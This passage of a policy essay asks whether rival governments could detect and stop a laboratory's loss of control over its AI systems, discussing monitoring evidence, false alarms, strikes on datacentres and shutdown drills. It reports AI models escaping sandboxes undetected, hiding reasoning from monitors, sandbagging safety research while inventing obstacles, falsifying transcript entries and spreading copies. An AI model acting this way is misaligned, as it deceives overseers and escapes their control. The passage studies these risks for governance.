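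METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

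The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their finding matters for deterrence because a laboratory's control will shrink as its models improve if it depends mainly on the models being weak, even if the laboratory stays just as careful. A rival that measured a government's ability to comply in 2026 therefore could not rely on the result a year later.

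### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, seem to conflict. Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026) describes Anthropic's own test, in which researchers deliberately weakened a sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, close to the 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

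AISI asked a pre-release model, with its safeguards off, to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program watched its actions but not its written reasoning. The model refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for every model tested earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps.

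Anthropic's test measured what the model tended to do, and AISI's measured what it could do when instructed. A model can become less likely to misbehave while also becoming harder to stop if it does. If training has really made Mythos 5.2 less likely to leave its sandbox, control over it has improved in everyday use. But if that tendency later changes, the people monitoring it have less chance of noticing.

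The figure in Anthropic's test may also be low partly because the model suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering this does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of such an effect and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

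An AI that mistakes the real world for a test can also be dangerous. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told during testing that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

Investigators understood the Hugging Face agents largely by reading their written reasoning, which may not work for much longer. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties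 that let people monitor AI are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

"Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

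The gap coincided with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Many tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. That makes the behaviour less sinister but no easier to detect. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company did not find the exact cause.

Laboratories increasingly need AI to find out what their AI is doing. METR had to rely on AI systems for much of its analysis of the Hugging Face agents, and it describes those systems as often unreliable. Anthropic used Claude to search for Claude's own misconduct. If models do this work badly without anyone noticing, a laboratory could receive reassuring reports while its control was getting worse. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control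 has already fallen behind what AI can do.

### What a rival can see from abroad

A foreign government would usually know less than the laboratory. The AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem argues that rivals can deter one another only if they can follow one another's progress, and that chips and datacentres are a poor guide to it. A better algorithm could produce a sudden advance without new chips or datacentres, possibly too quickly for other countries to react. More aggressive spying could reveal more, but it could also alarm the other side.

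Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would leave months or years to react and that ordinary espionage is enough to begin with. These replies are reasonable for judging how advanced a project is, but they work less well for judging whether it is under control. Satellites can photograph a datacentre and its substation, and analysts can estimate how much power it draws. But a chip uses the same electricity whether a person or another AI system chose the experiment it is running. The Hugging Face agents were working inside a test that OpenAI had authorised, on computers it had assigned to them, so the building might not have looked unusual.

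A spy inside the company might not have done much better. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the fourth incident between January and August, so stolen emails could not have revealed it. The transcript existed, but a spy would have had to find it among hundreds of millions.

A rival would sometimes learn of a loss of control by becoming a victim of it. A Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the reactor exploded in April 1986, before Moscow had told the world. An AI system leaves no such trace while it stays inside its laboratory, but it can leave many once it attacks someone else's network. Hugging Face saw the agents before OpenAI understood what they were doing. However, a victim cannot easily tell whether someone ordered the attack.

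The clearest outside sign that a laboratory had lost control of its AI might appear only when people were regaining it. If the laboratory stopped its training runs in an emergency, its power use would suddenly fall by a large amount. A rival might read that as a crisis, a technical fault or an ordinary pause between projects, depending heavily on what it already feared.

### False alarms and missed cases

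Suppose a rival assesses foreign AI projects 1,000 times, and control has been lost in 20 of those cases. Its best indicator flags 80 percent of the losses and 10 percent of the projects still under control. The indicator will produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 percent of its alarms will be correct.

Now suppose the rival believes that one project in five is out of control. It will expect the same indicator to produce 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so it will give each alarm a two-thirds chance of being correct. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence, and one would telephone while the other prepared an attack. The numbers are invented, but the problem exists whenever real losses of control are rare.

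A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. In the first example, another indicator of the same quality would confirm about 13 of the correct alarms and 10 of the false ones, raising the chance that an alarm is right to 57 percent when both indicators support it. Power use and heat from the roof are not independent, because both mainly show how hard the machines are working. A defector's account and an attack on a foreign network would be closer to independent.

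A rival acting on a false alarm might sabotage a project that its operators had under control. The host government would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate. Other governments would have a reason to hide and fortify their own projects, which would make the next alarm harder to check. The host might be unable to disprove the alarm before an attack, since it is very hard to prove that no system anywhere is misbehaving. In 2003, Iraq could not convince the United States that it had no weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

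If other states missed a real loss of control, they would not threaten the host, help it or protect their own hospitals and power grids, and the AI systems would gain time. States have missed large programmes before. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons work in institutes that looked civilian, and Western governments began to grasp its scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Pasechnik knew what his institute was doing, but the staff of an AI laboratory might have nothing to reveal because they had missed the problem themselves.

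Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed loss of control depends on the response. A government should be willing to make a telephone call on weak evidence, since a mistaken call would do little harm, whereas a mistaken missile strike could start a war. This favours asking and offering help first, and reserving threats and sabotage for much stronger evidence. Asking first is less useful if the danger is moving fast, because the host's first answer may be sincere but wrong, as OpenAI's would have been in early July.

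### What would settle the matter

Better incident records would show whether the time available to act is growing or shrinking. Each record would include when the incident began, when someone first noticed it, when a person with authority understood it, and when the last affected system stopped. The four delays in the table above are too few to show a trend, and they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. Laboratories could estimate how many incidents they miss by planting harmless fake ones in their records and counting how many their monitors catch.

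The records would have to be kept where the agents can't access them. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These were all apparently small trials, but METR could not rule out more sophisticated falsification. Reporting rules would also have to cover internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

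Shutdown drills would test *k* more directly. Officials could arrive unannounced, order a project to stop and time how long staff took to confirm that every copy had stopped, including one the organisers had hidden on a rented server. Passing would show only that a laboratory could stop systems that did not resist. Researchers could make the drill harder by instructing a model in a secure sandbox to avoid shutdown, but a more capable system might use different tricks.

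Records and drills will persuade a rival only if someone it trusts can check them. METR's work shows how much such checks depend on access. OpenAI first invited METR's investigators for two days, then let them return twice and gave them more data, and each return substantially deepened their understanding of the incident. Even so, OpenAI chose the period they would cover and could redact the report, and the investigators could not run the main model. They also say they worried while writing the report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. One commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as American air-crash investigators.

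METR wants future investigations to trace misconduct to the training that caused it and to judge whether the company's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts. Such an inquiry would also suit a foreign government, which would need to know quickly whether the systems were still running but could wait to learn why they had misbehaved.

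Inspectors with access would also need agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models only to score well on the existing tests. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can develop standards. Beijing is unlikely to be satisfied by an American company's assurances if the evaluators endorsing them are also American and cannot show all their reasons, as METR could not after Anthropic's redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried out inspections at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of them American companies. A joint American and Chinese team inspecting laboratories in both countries would be more convincing but much harder to arrange.

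A threat could still work after trouble had begun if drills showed that laboratories could find and stop every copy of an AI system within a day, and records showed that staff usually understood an incident within a week. But if companies kept discovering incidents by accident months later, a government threatened at that stage would not yet know it had anything to stop. Rivals would then have to warn the government themselves or rely on demands made in advance, such as keeping tamper-proof records and admitting inspectors.

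## Whether outside force could stop a project its own government cannot

If persuasion fails, other states can still attack the project itself, but they must be able to find the AI systems and reach them.

The host government can send in police or cut the power, so it usually has better access to the project than any attacker. Outside force helps most when the host is unwilling to act, does not believe it has lost control, or can no longer use these tools, perhaps because the AI systems have broken into its communications.

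### When the systems run only in known datacentres

Force is most likely to work if the AI systems have not spread. They stop if their machines lose power, and a foreign state could cut that power by cyberattack or bombing. Mazarr points out that hundreds of AI-related targets are out of reach without nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but a runaway project might occupy only a few sites.

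The attacker would have to know which sites to hit. It would also have to be sure that the AI systems had not already left those sites, and a missile would destroy the records most likely to show whether they had.

If the host consented, a missile strike would probably be unnecessary. Engineers could cut the power, preserve the records and check whether any copies of the AI had got out, while foreign governments watched. Consent would make the operation safer and more thorough, but a host able to help this much could probably have stopped the project alone.

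### When copies run elsewhere in the host country

The search becomes much harder if copies have reached rented servers or the computers of other companies. A copy of a leading model needs a server full of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, which narrows the search. But the file that stores the model fits on a few ordinary drives and can stay there unnoticed until a person or another AI system loads it.

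If copies of the AI are running at 20 sites and each attack independently has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping every copy is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Even that figure assumes the attacker has found all 20 sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

An attacker could try to black out a whole region instead. This would harm hospitals and hinder the engineers searching for the copies, and many datacentres would keep running on backup generators.

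The host's consent would make the most difference in this case. Its government could order cloud companies to search their servers and close suspicious accounts at hundreds of sites at once. A foreign state would have to hack into much of the country's computing industry to do the same, and the host might easily take that as the start of a war.

### When copies run abroad

An attack on the host country does not stop copies of the model running elsewhere. The attacker can send police and engineers after any copies on its own soil without asking the host. It would still want the host's help, because the laboratory's staff would know best how to recognise the model and how it might hide. Shutting down copies in other countries would require the cooperation of those countries' governments.

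Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's warning that a superintelligent system could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A state with little to lose might accept the offer and keep its copy.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and quickly against an AI that had spread around the world. He leaves out missile strikes on power and computing facilities because they would be difficult to carry out globally. He considers three other options and finds none reliable.

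The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large datacentres may be especially well shielded. The pulse could also disable the power grids that people would need to fight back. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike.

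Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but disrupt essential services, and the network has so many alternative routes that parts of it would probably keep working. Specialised AI programs that hunted down the rogue system would do less damage, but nobody knows whether they would work, and they might escape control themselves.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND also ran on this kind of emergency in 2025. The players, who included current and former American officials, first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. Many players thought that by then it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. The designers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercises are evidence of how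 officials might reason, but only weak evidence of how far a real system would spread.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, but they thought isolating suspect datacentres was worthwhile whoever was responsible.

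### How much past attacks delayed nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and experts still disagree about how much time each one bought.

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A nearly finished reactor | Several years, or none |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009 to 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Up to two years, or very little |
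| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Uranium enrichment plants and related sites | From a few months to two years |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in one raid. The reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons, and French engineers and international inspectors had been watching it. Supporters of the strike say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb in the 1980s, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it turned an unfocused effort into a determined one. After the raid, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, and by some accounts the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

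Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. American officials told The New York Times that the cyber campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed this because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

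In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the Fordow plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could use if it rebuilt its plants. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, partly to stop the nuclear programme, which the first campaign had clearly not ended.

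These precedents are discouraging if the aim is to stop every copy of an AI system. A nuclear programme that loses a tenth of its centrifuges enriches less uranium, but an AI that loses a tenth of its copies may be almost as dangerous as before. However, an AI project may be easier to set back in two respects. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so a state under sanctions might find them slower to replace than centrifuges. Also, Iraq and Iran wanted to rebuild their programmes, while a government frightened by its own AI systems might not.

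### Datacentres as targets in war

Recent wars give some direct evidence about attacks on datacentres. Russia hit a Ukrainian government datacentre with a missile at the start of its 2022 invasion. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before so that it could move government data to cloud servers abroad, and its services survived. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions.

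Commercial datacentres are evidently easy to hit, and their customers can often continue elsewhere. But neither attacker was trying to stop an AI system. Training a leading model takes far more specialised chips than keeping a government's records, so a laboratory would have fewer datacentres to move to. Wildeford and Delaney nevertheless expect that a determined state could rebuild its datacentres or move the training to other ones.

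### Reasons to strike, and the effect of better defences

Force is useful only if a state is willing to use it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a state might go to war over AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version, considers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

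According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the paper names four things that affect the decision to attack: how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders are most tempted to attack when they expect AGI to bring a sudden and lasting military advantage.

The paper's low estimate may not apply to a runaway project, because the attacker would fear the AI systems themselves even if it trusted the host government. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. But a loss of control might not be visible until the systems had spread, and by then a strike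 would achieve less.

Burdette and Demelash propose that countries discourage attacks by building datacentres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant. Hardening mainly keeps out foreign attackers. It does little to stop a host government that wants to shut a project down, because the government's engineers can still cut the power. Dispersal is more troublesome, because it gives the host more places to check too.

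Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better defences could defeat both hacking and covert sabotage, which would remove the gradual steps that MAIM relies on and leave only missiles. Leading projects may use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in their software, and AI surveillance may expose saboteurs. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage even in wartime. With only missiles left, a state might fire on a datacentre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there, and the mistake could lead to nuclear war.

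It is too early to say that defences will become that strong. AI also helps attackers find flaws, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody yet knows which side will benefit more. If a laboratory had put AI systems in charge of its security and then lost control of them, those systems could keep out rescuers as well as spies.

### How much time an interruption buys

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no safety or security incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

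The delay to dangerous AI may be far shorter than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated that the six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run, but its researchers continued to work with the models they already had.

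Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research is shorter but could matter more, because it would recur. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

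Taking computing power away from research would have a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. All these figures come from forecasting models that nobody can test yet.

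Sabotage could resemble either kind of delay. An attacker that spoiled one training run would do roughly what Anthropic did to itself, and the laboratory could keep working with its older models. Destroying the computers would slow everything that ran on them.

Automation makes a laboratory faster but also more vulnerable to losing its computers. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of new ideas is √labour × √computing power for experiments. Suppose a strike destroys half of a laboratory's computers. If people do all the research, the rate falls to √0.5, or 71 percent of what it was. If AI systems on the same computers do all the research, the strike also halves the labour, and the rate falls to 50 percent. If replacing the computers takes six months, the automated laboratory loses three months of progress and the human one loses a little less than two.

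The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Anthropic chose its delay and planned to use it for safety work. A laboratory recovering from an attack would be busy with repairs, and its government might order it to work faster and in secret, as Iraq's did after Osirak.

After a loss of control, slowing research is no longer enough, because the systems already running are the danger. A strike that stopped most of them for a week would help only if people used that time to find the remaining copies and secure the networks the systems could attack next.

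### How the host might respond

A host that knew it had lost control might welcome foreign force. In January 2013, Mali's government asked France for help against advancing militants, and French forces were fighting the next day. An invitation would remove most of the legal objection to a strike, and the host could tell the foreign forces what to target.

Few governments would ask foreigners to bomb a datacentre that their own army could reach. They are more likely to invite foreign engineers, or to accept a strike if their own forces could no longer act. The attacker would have to confirm that the invitation was genuine and came from someone with the authority to give it. Even then, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a warning from the nuclear age that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, and an air-defence crew might not have heard about the invitation.

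A host that believed it was still in control would see a strike as an unprovoked attack. Past targets have reacted very differently. Israel said nothing in public after secretly destroying a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate. Iran, when struck in 2025, fired missiles at Israel and later, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but a state hosting advanced AI probably would. If that state cut off contact after a strike, the attacker would also lose access to the people best able to help find any surviving copies of the AI.

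A rough calculation shows how much consent could change the decision. Suppose that a runaway AI and a war with the host would each do the attacking state 100 units of harm, and that the state sees a 50 percent chance that control has been lost and a 30 percent chance that the host would answer a strike with war.

- **Known datacentres:** if the strike has a 90 percent chance of stopping the systems, it prevents an expected loss of 45 and risks 30.
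- **Copies at 20 sites:** the chance of success falls to 36 percent, so the strike prevents a loss of only 18 and still risks 30.
- **The same 20 sites, at the host's request:** if the chance that control has been lost rises to 95 percent and the chance of war falls to 2 percent, the strike prevents a loss of 34 and risks 2.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the people the strike itself would kill. They also leave out any harm from a failed strike, which might prompt the surviving systems to hide or spread.

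An attacker could warn the host first and give it a few hours to check. That would lower the risk of a needless war, but any AI systems reading the host's messages would get the warning too.

### Evidence that would change the assessment

The case for force depends heavily on whether AI systems can keep running outside the laboratory that built them. Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of a commercial cloud by measuring whether a model can copy itself, obtain computing power and keep running for weeks while people search for it. A strike on a few known datacentres would look more promising if capable models usually failed this test, but would probably miss some copies if they usually passed or could run well on ordinary computers.

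A reliable register of advanced chips would also help, because governments would then know how many places could run a leading model, and so whether a search might involve 20 sites or 20,000. Records from the datacentres hit in the Gulf could show how long operators took to restore service and how much work they moved elsewhere in the meantime.

The most useful evidence would come from a joint exercise in which American and Chinese officials had to confirm a request for help, notify their air defences and shut down a list of servers in both countries. If the exercise took days, outside force would probably come too late to stop a fast-moving system, even with the host's consent.
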